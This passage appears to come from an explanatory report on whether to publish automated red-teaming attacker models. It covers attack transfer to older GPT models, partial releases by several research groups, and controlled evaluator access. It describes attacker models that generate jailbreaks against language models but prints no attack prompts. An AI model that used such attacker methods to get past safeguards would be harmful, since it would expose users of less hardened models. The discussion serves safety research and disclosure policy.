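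Hardening one model does not protect people who use another. Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT models that it had not trained against, and the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. Publishing the attacks after fixing the newest model would therefore still expose users of older ones.

Withholding the attacker model's weights probably delays misuse more than it prevents it, because published methods let others train their own attacker models. AdvPrompter's code is public, and *Climbing the Hill* appeared only about two months after GPT-Red. But the cost of training against the most robust models limits both attackers and independent testers.

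Most groups have released only part of their work. The AdvGame code is public, but *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* recommends keeping attack prompts, training records and trained attackers in controlled settings for authorised testing. *Learning to Attack and Defend* acknowledges that its methods could be misused, redacts some of its examples and releases no new datasets. OpenAI published GPT-Red's general design and some of its attacks but did not release the model.

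Other researchers benefit most from the code and methods, while a trained attacker aimed at a current commercial model is the easiest part to misuse. A developer could keep that attacker private and still let outside evaluators run it, retrain it against the hardened model, and publish the attack success and over-refusal rates.
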